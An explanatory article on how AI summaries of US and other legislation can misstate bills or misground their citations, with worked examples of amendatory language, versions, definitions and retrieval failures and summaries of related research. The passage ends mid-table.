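# Citation Faithfulness in AI Summaries of Bills and Hearing Records

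## What a cited summary of a bill or hearing promises its reader

Citation faithfulness means that the passages a text cites support the claims that cite them. Researchers mostly use the term for the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators and their staff now use these models to summarize bills, amendments and testimony, and some of the tools attach citations so that the reader can open the source at the right place. A cited summary gives its reader an account of the document and a way to check that account. The subject is complicated mostly because either one can be good when the other is bad.

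### Bills, versions and hearing records

A bill is a proposed law. In the US Congress, it is pending from the day a member introduces it until final passage or until that two-year Congress adjourns for good. An unenacted bill is dead after that adjournment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025), and a member has to introduce it again for it to be considered. An amendment is a proposed change to a pending text, which may itself be an amendment. Some amendments alter one word, but an "amendment in the nature of a substitute" replaces the entire text of a measure, according to the Congress.gov *Glossary*. The bill keeps its number even though the new text may be "somewhat, substantially, or entirely different", in the words of *Congressional Bills*, a guide on the Government Publishing Office's GovInfo site.

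A bill number therefore refers to a series of texts. The introduced version is the one a member first submits. The reported version includes any changes a committee made, the engrossed version is the text as one chamber passed it, and the enrolled version is the final text that both chambers passed in identical form. GovInfo lists about fifty types of version, though most bills never advance far enough to have a second one. For the bills that do, a citation to "section 4" is incomplete until the reader knows which version it refers to, because a summary can be right about the introduced text but wrong about the one being considered on the floor.

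Committees hold hearings to gather information from witnesses. The hearing record consists of the transcript, the written testimony and other submitted documents, which ProQuest's *Committee Hearings* says can include exhibits, reports and letters from interested parties. Most hearings are published two months to two years after they are held, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, and ProQuest notes that committees never publish some of them. A staff member who needs a summary the same week has to start from something else, such as the witnesses' prepared statements or a commercial service's unofficial transcript. Unlike a bill, the record contains statements by people who disagree with one another, so a claim about a hearing is often worthless without the name of the speaker.

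### Who writes the summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research office inside the Library of Congress, summarizes federal bills and has done so since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). In *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (2024), Perkins says her team provides "the TL;DR version of legislation". According to a copy of the Congress.gov *Glossary* archived in 2017, an analyst writes a short summary, under a length limit, when a member introduces a bill. If the bill then receives action, such as from a committee, an analyst writes a longer summary that details its effect on programs and current law. A final summary is written if the bill is enacted. Each summary is labeled with its date and the version of the bill it describes.

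The Congressional Research Service (CRS) stands behind its bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, made a general promise to a House committee in June 2026 that "whatever we give you is going to be accurate", according to the transcript that the Committee on House Administration published as *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. Readers accept a summary because they trust CRS, and few will compare it with the bill.

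Some states have a similar arrangement. California's Legislative Counsel writes summaries, and a joint rule of Colorado's legislature requires its legal office to summarize every bill. Dahlberg, in *Bill Summaries*, recommends the Colorado summaries to legislators who are short of time before a committee meeting, but warns them to look for an updated version once a bill has left its first chamber. Most state and local legislatures had nothing comparable when *BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) introduced the first dataset for teaching software to summarize US legislation. Outside the United States, ministries and parliamentary staff often share the work. In Britain, the department behind a government bill writes explanatory notes, and the House of Commons Library publishes its own briefings. In Australia, the government provides an explanatory memorandum, and the Parliamentary Library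 publishes a digest.

Models are used for this work mainly because of its volume. In June 2026, Legis1 (2026), which covers Congress, counted more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress. That figure probably included resolutions, but bills alone have since passed 15,000. Congress numbers its bills in order, and by December 18, 2025, the tracking site Plural Policy listed bills up to H.R. 6856 in the House and S. 3577 in the Senate. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists another 5,069 bills from January 3 through August 31, 2026, for a total of about 15,500.

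Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, acknowledged a "huge backlog" of bill summaries in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*. CRS analysts now summarize bills headed to the floor first, Donfried told the Committee on House Administration. That order is sensible, but most bills never leave committee, so most bills wait. CRS has tried using models on the backlog, but fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The Library of Congress wants $5.4 million for a platform to develop and manage models for CRS and the Library's own collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

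Others already use AI to summarize bills. LexisNexis, whose State Net service tracks legislation for paying customers, generates a new summary for every qualifying version of a bill loaded since mid-December 2025. Qualifying versions have between 1,500 and 500,000 characters, a range that covers more than 95 percent of the bills in State Net; budget bills and resolutions are excluded. Legislators' offices also build tools. Representative Keith Self's staff made one that summarizes introduced bills and recommends floor strategies, at less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. At that price, an office can get a summary of any bill, including the thousands that no CRS analyst has summarized.

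No institution vouches for the individual sentences in an AI summary of a bill or hearing. The model composes every sentence, even in summaries that LexisNexis describes as "grounded entirely" in official text, a phrase that describes only what goes into the model. Citations are supposed to let readers check for themselves what they used to trust an institution to get right.

### How a tool finds something to cite

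Many tools that cite their sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches its documents before it writes. The software splits the documents, which might be one long bill or every bill of a session, into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a user requests a summary or asks a question, the software finds the passages that look closest to the request. It adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model doesn't receive passages that the search didn't select, and nothing in the procedure forces its sentences to stay within the passages it does receive. For a short bill, a tool can skip the search and put the whole text into the prompt. The model then receives everything in the bill, but it can still write sentences that the bill doesn't support.

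### Support, faithfulness and reliance

A bill that Kornilova and Eidelman print as a specimen will do for an example. It would have the Department of Education make grants to nonprofit organizations for school projects that teachers lead. Under section 4(a)(3)(A), an organization that receives a grant must reserve at least 90 percent of it for subgrants. Under the next subparagraph, (B), it may use at most 10 percent for administrative purposes. Suppose a model writes the following, with a citation to subparagraph (A):

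> Grant recipients must pass on at least 90 percent of the money as subgrants and may spend up to 10 percent on administration.

A claim is one checkable statement, and this sentence contains two. The cited passage is the source text that the citation points to, here subparagraph (A). It supports a claim if someone who read only that passage would have to accept that the source states the claim. Subparagraph (A) supports the claim about the 90 percent but not the one about the 10 percent. From (A) alone, a reader could work out that no more than a tenth of the grant is left over, but not that the bill lets anyone spend it on administration. The second claim is true, but it is misgrounded, meaning that it has a real citation to a passage that does not support it.

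Whether a citation supports a claim depends on how much text it covers. Citing all of section 4(a)(3) would have supported both claims. Citing the whole bill would have supported every true claim about its provisions, but the reader would have had to read the bill to check them. A useful citation is narrow enough to save the reader work and wide enough to include what the claim needs. In legislation, these two requirements conflict. For example, the subgrants in subparagraph (A) go to "eligible entities", a term defined in another section.

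A summary is faithful if all its claims agree with the source and it omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding. This standard applies to the summary as a whole and is separate from the standard for citations. The sentence above could appear in a faithful summary even though its citation is faulty, and a summary with flawless citations could still be unfaithful because of what it leaves out.

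A model relies on a cited passage if it drew the claim from that passage, rather than producing the claim from memory and adding the citation afterwards. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean only this. A model that had seen the grant bill in its training data could write "at least 90 percent" from memory and then cite subparagraph (A), and the reader would see the same summary that a careful model would have written. If a committee then changed the figure to 80, a model that relied on the new text would report 80, while one working from memory might still report 90 and cite the amended passage.

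### Four ways to fail

Four kinds of failure matter most in cited summaries. On the grant bill they would look like this:

- The source contradicts the claim: "Recipients may spend up to 20 percent of the grant on administration", where the bill allows 10.
- The claim is true but has the wrong citation: "Recipients may spend up to 10 percent of the grant on administration", with a citation to a later clause that caps administrative costs on subgrants at two percent.
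- The claim overstates its passage: "Subgrants go only to projects for high-need schools or for low-income or minority students", with a citation to a clause that gives such projects priority.
- A material omission hides behind a correct citation: "Nonprofit organizations may compete for grants", with no mention that an applicant must show it can run a national or multistate program, or one that reaches at least 100,000 students.

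The omission is the hardest of these to define, because whether it misleads depends on the reader. The official summary that Kornilova and Eidelman print with the bill also leaves out the size condition. That is probably fine for a member who wants to know roughly what the bill does, but the condition is the most important thing in the bill for a member whose district has a small nonprofit hoping to apply.

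When a hearing summary omits something important, it is often a speaker's view. At the June 2026 hearing on CRS and AI, the chairman said in prepared remarks that the tool from Self's office was early proof that AI can help members with oversight and legislative analysis. According to the Committee on House Administration, Donfried, the CRS director, told the committee that she lacked confidence in the accuracy of AI models in producing analysis for members. A summary that correctly cited the chairman's view but omitted Donfried's would mislead readers about the hearing, even though it contained no false sentence.

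People usually associate chatbots with a different mistake, citing something that does not exist. An invented bill number is easy to catch. A search on Congress.gov returns either nothing or, because so many numbers are in use, an unrelated bill whose title reveals the error. Software can make the same check without interpreting the text.

A wrong citation to a real passage survives that check. The link opens, the passage comes from the right bill, and it probably shares much of the claim's vocabulary, as the two clauses on administrative costs do. If the claim is also true, a colleague who knows the bill well won't object to it, so the error comes to light only when someone reads the cited passage. Overstatement takes even closer reading, because the passage is about the same thing as the claim and the only difference may be one word like "priority". A reader who opens every link can still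 miss a material omission, because every claim in the summary has support. The condition about 100,000 students is in a subsection that the summary never cites, so the reader would have to go through the bill to find it, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

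## Why bill text is easy to misstate

Many bills consist largely of edits to other laws, and drafters write them for readers who have the existing law open beside them. Even a bill that stands alone may put a rule in one section, the exception in another and the start date at the end. A model that receives only some of this text has to fill in the rest from memory or leave it out. The resulting sentence can closely match the cited words and still misstate what the bill would do.

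### Amendatory language

Amendatory language gives instructions for editing an existing law. A bill can insert new text, strike text, or strike text and replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The instruction often identifies the text to strike by its first few words alone.

The U.S. Senate's *Job Protection Act* (2025), S. 408, would amend the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which entitles eligible employees to 12 weeks of leave for reasons such as the birth of a child. Section 3 of the bill goes to the older law's definition of an employer. It strikes "50 or more employees", together with "all that follows through the end of the clause", and inserts "1 or more employees". A model could reasonably summarize this as:

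> The bill lowers the threshold for coverage from 50 employees to one.

That is true but incomplete, because the bill also deletes a 20-week test without mentioning it. The test appears in the U.S. Code, which arranges federal law by subject, right after the struck words. An employer must currently have its 50 employees "for each working day during each of 20 or more calendar workweeks" in this year or the last. A model that had learned the test from its training data could make a worse error and write that the bill covers anyone with "at least one employee for 20 weeks of the year". The owner of a shop that employs one person from May through August would then wrongly conclude that the bill didn't apply to the shop.

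Section 2 is even harder to summarize correctly. It replaces the law's list of workers who are not eligible for leave with one exclusion, for certain federal employees. Current law already excludes those employees, so the replacement only removes the other item on the list, which excludes anyone at a worksite with fewer than 50 employees if the employer has fewer than 50 within 75 miles. The bill contains no reference to worksites or miles, so someone working from the bill alone could plausibly write "The bill would exclude some federal employees from leave under the Act", as if that restriction were new. Section 2 also strikes "subparagraphs (C) and (D)", and only someone with the law at hand would know that (D) is a special eligibility rule for airline flight crews.

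Some instructions apply to a word wherever it occurs. Representative McClain Delaney's proposal in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* strikes "employee" "each place it appears" in one paragraph of the same Act and inserts "employee or covered servicemember". That paragraph defines "parent" and uses "employee" three times, so the edit changes whose parents count. A model could easily write instead that covered servicemembers would gain a right to take leave.

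In a bill, "this Act" can mean either the bill or the older law it amends. Drafters describe the text that a bill adds to an older law as "inside the quotes", because the bill prints it in quotation marks, and everything else as "outside the quotes". Text inside the quotes has to read as if it were already part of the older law, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026). Inside the quotes, "this Act" therefore means the older law, and "section 5" means section 5 of that law. The Job Protection Act uses "this Act" both ways. Its exclusion for federal employees, inside the quotes, refers to a subchapter "as added by title II of this Act", meaning the 1993 Act. In section 4, outside the quotes, "This Act" means the bill. A model that confuses the two could report that title II of the bill creates leave rules for federal employees,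 and cite words that appear to confirm it, even though the bill has four sections and no title II.

Some states print the affected law in the bill and mark the changes. This supplies the missing text, but the meaning then depends on formatting. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026), a Thomson Reuters study of software that processes state bills, gives an example from Idaho's House Bill 66, which changes how a commission notifies people of hearings. To replace registered mail with email, the bill strikes through "registered or certified mail" and underlines "email or certified mail". If software extracts the text without the formatting, the model receives "registered or certified mail email or certified mail" and may report that all three methods are allowed.

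Colorado bills normally show repealed law in strike type. LegiSource's *Minding Your Strike Types and Small Caps* explains that for very long repeals, a sponsor may instead choose a "straight repealer", which names the provision without reprinting it. A one-line bill can therefore remove 30 pages of law, and a summary of that line would not tell readers what those pages contained.

### From 50 employees to 25

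A small invented case shows how such an edit defeats a citation. The existing law has a rule and, in another subsection, an exemption:

> Section 12(a). An employer with 50 or more employees shall give each employee a work schedule 14 days in advance.
>
> Section 12(d). Subsection (a) does not apply to a seasonal employer.

Section 2 of the bill contains one instruction:

> Section 12(a) is amended by striking "50" and inserting "25".

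A model summarizes the bill and cites section 2:

> Employers with 25 or more employees must comply with the scheduling law.

Someone who read only the cited passage would learn that a number in another law changes from 50 to 25. They wouldn't learn that the number refers to employees rather than days or dollars, or that section 12(a) imposes a duty. If section 12(a) instead allowed employers with fewer than 50 employees to apply for a waiver, the bill would contain the same words but would take the waiver away from employers with 25 to 49 employees. The claim is therefore misgrounded, because the bill is only part of the evidence for it and a reader also needs section 12(a).

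A citation to section 12(a) would support the claim about the threshold, but the summary would still mislead. The owner of a summer camp with 30 employees would conclude that the bill imposed a new duty on the camp, when section 12(d) already exempts seasonal employers. The bill doesn't mention them because it doesn't change that exemption, so a model could read the whole bill correctly and still miss it.

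A faithful summary would read:

> The bill would extend the scheduling law, which now covers employers with 50 or more employees, to those with 25 or more. Seasonal employers would remain exempt.

The first sentence needs citations to section 2 of the bill and section 12(a) of the law, and the second needs a citation to section 12(d) of the law. Only one of these passages is in the bill. Even all three citations aren't strictly enough, because "remain" is correct only if nothing else in the bill changes section 12(d), and a reader can confirm that only by checking the whole bill.

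H.R. 3999, introduced in 2014, would have lowered the worksite figure in the Family and Medical Leave Act from 50 to 25. In the Library of Congress summary, which ProPublica's *H.R.3999* reprints, the analyst wrote that the bill "Continues to exempt" employees at smaller worksites and put "currently 50" in parentheses after the new figures. Those details come from the existing law, which the analyst evidently consulted.

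A summary can correctly state that an exemption would remain in the law and still badly mislead readers about its effect. Under the tax rules on health coverage in the U.S. Code, an employer is large if it averaged at least 50 full-time employees in the previous year. A separate subparagraph provides that an employer does not count as having more than 50 if it exceeds that number on 120 days or fewer and the extra employees are seasonal workers. If a bill changed 50 to 25 in the main rule only, the seasonal worker exemption would remain but help nobody, because an employer that counts as having no more than 50 employees could still have 25 or more.

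### Cross-references and definitions

When one provision refers to another, it often borrows a definition, an exception or a procedure from it, as noted in *Bundesrecht* (2026), which introduces software for reading German statutory references. Without the other provision, the rule is incomplete. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) counted 24,360 links from one law to another in 1,660 documents of Greek primary legislation from 2019 through 2025, or about 15 per document.

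Reading the provision that a bill refers to may not be enough, because the bill can change how that provision applies. For one kind of leave, the U.S. Code uses the Family and Medical Leave Act's definition of an employer but substitutes "fewer than 500 employees" for the 50-employee test. A model that found the definition but missed the substitution would write, "Employers with 50 or more employees must provide this leave." If it cited the definition, a reader who opened the link would find the number 50 there, and the citation would appear to support the wrong rule.

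Laws also contain wrong references. In 2023, Congress provided that 12 months of honorable military service would satisfy "the service requirement in section 101(1)(A)" of the same Act for certain public employees. But section 101(1) defines "commerce" and has no subparagraph (A). The editors of the U.S. Code added a note that the reference "probably should be 101(2)(A)", which does contain a service requirement. A model that takes the reference literally will go to the wrong provision. If it corrects the reference without saying so, its claim will be true, but a reader who follows the reference in the cited passage will find the definition of "commerce".

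A model can reproduce a cross-reference without applying the clause it refers to. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tested models on translating consumer rules into formal logic. One rule allowed a company to close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or after it had complied with certain other clauses. The models wrote conditions such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied" but didn't link them to their translations of those clauses, so the conditions could never be met. More detailed prompting didn't fix this. The equivalent mistake in a summary would be to say that a company may close a complaint only if the consumer agrees, leaving out the option of complying with the other clauses.

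Definitions are easy to misstate because a defined term usually looks like an ordinary word. In the health coverage rules, a "full-time employee" works an average of at least 30 hours a week. A summary that explained the term as "40 hours a week" would sound right but leave out many employees who meet the definition. The verb in a definition also matters. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel uses "means" for a complete list and "includes" for one that may have other members, so a summary that changes "includes A, B, and C" to "applies only to A, B, and C" is wrong.

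Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested how models answer without the relevant definition. Some of their multiple-choice questions used invented company vocabularies in which common words had special meanings. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra got 36.5 percent of the questions about these words wrong, against 4.2 percent for words with their usual meaning. With short definitions based on the source, its error rate on the whole set fell from 18.2 percent to 1.8 percent. Asking the same question again did not reliably expose errors, as DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts on 93 of the 229 questions it had first got wrong.

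Definitions helped much less with real commercial contracts, possibly because a contract's definitions refer to exhibits and other clauses. They corrected 163 of the 320 errors that GPT-5.6-terra made on contract questions, but turned 83 of its correct answers into errors. Definitions in bills often refer to other text too, so the contract result is probably the better guide to legislation. It is still only a rough guide, because a model wrote the questions and answer keys, and Wu and Xiao found that the source did not support some of the keys they reviewed.

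### Exceptions and effective dates

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel generally starts from a template that puts the main rule first, then exceptions and special rules, with definitions and the effective date near the end. A short summary is likely to keep only the main rule. That is fine when the exceptions are narrow, but some exceptions remove most of the rule. Antonakaki and Ioannidis paraphrase a Greek labor provision that prohibits more than eight hours of work a day, then lets employer and employee agree on up to five more hours. A summary could cite this provision for "The law prohibits workdays of more than eight hours," but that is close to the opposite of the truth for a worker whose employer can get them to agree to longer days.

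A federal bill takes effect on enactment unless it specifies another date. A later date is easy to miss because, in a bill that amends another law, it belongs outside the quotation marks around the new text. In December 2019, Congress waived the usual length-of-service requirements for Government Accountability Office employees who take leave for a new child. According to the U.S. Code, a separate provision kept the change from applying to "any birth or placement occurring before October 1, 2020". A summary that read "Employees of the office can now take this leave without 12 months of service" would have been wrong for more than nine months after the law passed.

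A bill's effective date can also be earlier than its enactment. A tax bill printed in the Congressional Record in 2025 would apply to "taxable years beginning after December 31, 2024". If a summary gave the date of enactment as the starting point, a company relying on it would wrongly conclude that the bill didn't apply to its current tax year.

### Duties, permissions and money

In federal drafting, "shall" requires an action and "may" permits it. "May not" prohibits an action, although readers commonly take it for something weaker, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. The office gives the example "The Secretary may not accept an application after April 1, 2011." A summary could plausibly misstate this as "The Secretary does not have to accept late applications", which wrongly implies that the Secretary can choose to accept them.

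The word "shall" does not reliably identify a requirement, because it can also appear in a provision that grants permission. Under one provision in the U.S. Code, the Director of the Office of Management and Budget "shall have the authority to exclude for good cause" certain employees from a definition. A summary that says "The Director must exclude certain employees" turns this permission into a requirement.

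The usual mistake about money is to treat an authorization as a payment. A bill might contain this sentence:

> There is authorized to be appropriated $50,000,000 for fiscal year 2027.

A summary that says a bill "provides $50 million for the program in 2027" is wrong if the bill only authorizes that amount. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* describes an authorization of appropriations as guidance to a future Congress about funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* explains that an agency can spend only after an appropriations measure gives it budget authority, the legal power to commit the government to payments. Congress may later appropriate less than $50 million, or nothing.

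The sentence may not even add permission to spend. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, language that requires or permits the government to do something already implicitly authorizes an unlimited amount, and drafters add a figure to limit it. The wrong summary presents that limit as a grant. It is also unsafe to infer that a program without an authorization has no money, because an enacted appropriation "carries its own authorization", according to a Government Accountability Office statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*.

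### What a bill's supporters promise

Some bills open with a statement of purpose. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel discourages statements that merely summarize the bill, since any difference from the operative text can affect how people later interpret the law. Purpose statements can also lead to errors in AI summaries. They are in plain English and near the top of the bill, so a model can easily repeat them as a description of what the bill does. A citation to "the purpose of this Act is to guarantee safe workplaces" supports the claim that the bill aims to guarantee safe workplaces, but not the claim that it guarantees them.

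Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared what Greek ministers promised with what parliament enacted. They chose three promises for each of three laws, on labor, public contracts and civil protection, and used the model Llama 3.3 to look for each promise in the text. The model classified two of the nine as fulfilled, two as contradicted by exceptions, and five as deferred to later ministerial decisions. Article 67 of the labor law, for example, leaves the conditions and procedure to a joint ministerial decision that was due within six months but had not appeared when the researchers checked. A summary could cite the correct article and still overstate it by reporting such a promise as a right already in force.

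The researchers picked the nine promises themselves, so the sample cannot establish how often Greek laws fall short of ministers' speeches, and no legal expert has checked the model's verdicts. The same caution applies to the 312 passages that the model flagged as ambiguous in 20 laws. It flagged 45 percent of them for vague terms and 25 percent for leaving details to ministers. The researchers expect that it mistook some standard legal phrases for ambiguity and missed circular references between documents.

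They also counted words such as "is replaced" in 40 Greek laws and found them concentrated in the opening articles. This probably doesn't mean, as they concluded, that later laws keep rewriting those articles, because an article that contains "is replaced" is normally changing some other law. The count shows where Greek laws amend other laws, so a summarizer may need a second text to make sense of the opening articles.

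### Looking up the law

If much of a bill's meaning is in other laws, one remedy is to have software look them up. Bansal and colleagues tested one part of this, converting bills from PDF files into XML, a format that labels each section, amendment and citation so that software can process it. They used 153 bills, 103 from Idaho and 50 from New Jersey, with correct versions that an expert had checked.

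The study tested three of Anthropic's Claude models with three levels of tooling. At the first level, the model converted the bill on its own. At the second, it worked as a single agent with 47 tools, including one for looking up statutory citations. At the third, a pipeline modeled on Thomson Reuters' own production system divided the work among specialized agents with the same tools. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system misses an item or adds a wrong one. An amendment span is a stretch of text that the bill strikes or inserts. Finding a citation means marking it in the text, and resolving it means giving it the official identifier of the law it refers to.

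| Model | Tooling | Amendment spans | Finding citations | Resolving citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Model alone | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.024 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Single agent | 0.808 | 0.367 | 0.103 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Full pipeline | 0.876 | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model alone | 0.598 | 0.185 | 0.282 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Single agent | 0.871 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full pipeline | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
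| Opus 4.6 | Model alone | 0.653 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.593 |
| Opus 4.6 | Full pipeline | 0.898 | 0.943 | 0.943 |

Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's top tier at the time, scored 0.232 at resolving citations on its own and 0.943 in the full pipeline. A larger model couldn't close this gap because the identifiers are in an outside database, and general knowledge doesn't help in guessing them. Opus on its own scored slightly below Sonnet, the tier beneath it. In the pipeline, the lookup tool retrieves the identifier, so the model only has to recognize the citation and request the lookup.

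Recognizing when to request a lookup mattered a good deal. Haiku, the smallest model, scored only 0.103 at the second level, even with the lookup tool. It scored 0.801 in the full pipeline, where one agent handled only citations. That pipeline also saved intermediate results and gave each agent less text, so the study can't separate the effects of these three changes.

Of 167 full-pipeline outputs that contained citations, 32 still had at least one imperfect result. In 23 of these, the system resolved most citations but dropped a group of them without warning. Three had an identifier for a neighboring provision or the wrong level of detail, two had citations that the lookup failed to resolve, and one expanded a range of sections too far. The other three had the right identifier attached to slightly wrong text. The score for amendment spans stayed just below 0.9 even with the best combination,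 and it is slightly inflated because it ignores position. As many as 11.9 percent of the spans counted as correct could have been in the wrong place.

These figures measure how well models convert bills, not how accurately they summarize them. A summary can be correct without giving the publisher's identifier for every law it mentions, and even a perfectly converted bill still has to be interpreted. The study also covers only two states and one family of models, with a single run for each combination. On a combined score for text, structure and amendments, Opus in the full pipeline reached 0.976 on Idaho's bills but 0.809 on New Jersey's, which tend to be longer. Both states mark changes within the text of the law, so the amendment scores are little evidence of whether a model could carry out a federal instruction to strike "all that follows".

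The result is still encouraging for summaries, because a resolved citation identifies the law to fetch. In the scheduling example, a tool could retrieve all of section 12, make the edit and summarize the amended text, taking the exemption into account. Bansal and colleagues did not test those steps. A lookup also works only if the reference is right. Given "section 101(1)(A)" of the Family and Medical Leave Act, a tool could at best retrieve the definition of "commerce".

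## How retrieval picks the wrong or incomplete passage

Suppose a staff member asks a RAG tool, "Which employers would the scheduling bill cover?" The tool can lose information the answer depends on when it splits the documents, indexes them, ranks the passages or fills the model's context (the limited amount of text the model receives at once). The model then writes from what is left, so it can cite those passages accurately and still be wrong about the bill.

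In the invented example, the bill as introduced lowered the threshold in section 12(a) from 50 employees to 25. Now a committee reports a version with a different section 2:

> Section 12(a) is amended by striking "50" and inserting "35".

A summary written before the committee's vote still reads "Employers with 25 or more employees must comply with the scheduling law", with a link to section 2 of the introduced version. The link works and section 2 contains the number 25, but the bill would no longer affect employers with 25 to 34 employees. An owner with 30 employees would therefore prepare for a duty that the bill doesn't impose. A tool that runs a new search can make the same mistake if it finds the introduced version first.

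Most research on these failures concerns enacted statutes, regulations or court decisions, not pending bills. It is useful for identifying which steps fail and which repairs help, but its error rates don't carry over to bill summaries.

### Splitting the documents

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it after a fixed number of characters, wherever that falls. Suppose section 3 of the scheduling law defines an "employee" as someone who works at least 30 hours a week. The passage with section 12(a) would then contain the number 50 but not the definition, so a model given only that passage might count part-time workers.

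Splitting a bill into passages can just as easily separate a list item from its introduction. A North Carolina bill on AI chatbots, Senate Bill 963, has a clause on users' explicit consent, but the words that make it a duty are in the introduction to the list. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses this clause to explain how its system splits text. The system answers questions about 3,653 public documents, nearly all versions of US bills. It keeps headings, list introductions and attached qualifications with their clauses where it can, and if a list continues into another passage, it repeats the introduction there. When a search returns a very short passage, the system also adds the text on either side. Without that last step, the share of needed passages it found fell from 83.0 to 80.6 percent.

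Longer passages are another remedy. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, split Canadian court decisions into passages of 1,024 to 8,192 characters and found that search generally worked better with the longer ones. However, citations to longer passages take more time to check.

### Telling versions apart

To index a passage, the software usually converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find text that matches a question even when the wording differs. But embeddings are bad at distinguishing successive versions of a bill. The two versions of section 2 differ only in "25" and "35", so a question about which employers the bill covers matches both about equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem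 with a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days".

Retrieval may return passages from other versions even when the question names one. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), ordinary RAG answered a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js by retrieving passages from three versions that disagreed about whether a function was stable. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that a system that tracks versions answered 90 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RAG.

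Section numbers can also mislead retrieval. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of Chinese law, a search-based model answered a question about 2014 with Article 82 of the Securities Law from the 1998 version, although a revision had already renumbered that provision as Article 89. A committee can cause the same problem by inserting a new section 2 into a bill, which turns the old section 2 into section 3.

In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) measured what happens when an index has only one version of a law. They wrote 209 questions about French tax law as it stood on particular past dates and put them to eleven models. An answer counted as correct if it had both the right article and the right figure. On average, the models got 3.0 percent right from memory and did no better (2.7 percent) when the software gave them the current text of the right article. With an index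 of past and future versions, and software that picked the version by date, they got 98.3 percent right.

The two low scores are partly by design, because the researchers dropped any question that a model could answer from memory and kept almost none whose answer still appeared in the current text. The high score is more informative because it shows that choosing a version is easy once the index stores the dates and the software uses them instead of similarity. But every question came with a date, and more than four in five contained the article number.

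A staff member's question about a bill often doesn't specify a version, so the tool has to choose one. The date alone may not settle the choice, because the House and Senate can be working from different texts of the same bill on the same day. Indexing only the latest text would keep outdated figures out of new answers, but the tool could then no longer answer "What did the committee change?"

A wrong version of a law is also hard to catch by checking citations. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 test cases built from the decisions of three Thai courts. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the version of the section then in force didn't list siblings as heirs. Parliament later added them. A model given the current text cited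 the correct section but wrongly answered that the sister was entitled to the payment.

The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections each court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Three model judges graded the answers on the Thai bar examiners' 0-to-10 scale. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where a section had since changed and by 0.79 points where it had been repealed, because the model then received no text for it.

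On changed sections, amendments that altered the rule at issue caused a loss of 0.45 points, while amendments that altered only the wording caused none. The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the sections a model cited overlapped with the court's. That score fell by only 0.04 when the rule had changed. Someone who checked only the section numbers would have missed most of the loss. They would also pass the old summary of the scheduling bill, since the threshold is in section 2 of both versions.

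### Ranking by similarity

The software scores each passage against the question and keeps perhaps the top 10 or 15. A passage can resemble the question without answering it. In one of the Canadian tests, a person asked how to stop a former partner who kept coming back into the house, even after the police got involved. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers who had entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both the question and the passage involved police and an unwelcome entry, but in the passage the police were the ones who entered.

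Amendatory language is especially hard to find this way. The instruction in section 2 of the scheduling bill contains neither "employer" nor "schedule". If the bill opened with a statement about how unpredictable schedules harm workers, that statement would probably rank higher than the instruction for a question about which employers the bill covers, even though it contains no threshold.

Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, studied 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Experts had cited specific paragraphs to support the answers. Among the 50 passages that a standard search returned, these paragraphs had an average rank of 37, compared with about 25 for a random order. For one question about disclosure of evidence under the right to a fair trial, eight of the top ten passages concerned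 the media and freedom of expression.

Their remedy was a re-ranker, a small model that rescores the passages after the first search. To train it, they removed passages from the context of a larger model and measured how much each removal changed the probability of the answer. The re-ranker learned to predict this influence from the question and the passage. It moved the experts' paragraphs up to an average rank of 11 or 12, depending on the model that wrote the answers. The researchers then measured how often cited passages supported the sentences attached to them:

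| Model writing the answer | Standard search | Ordinary re-ranker | Re-ranker trained on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
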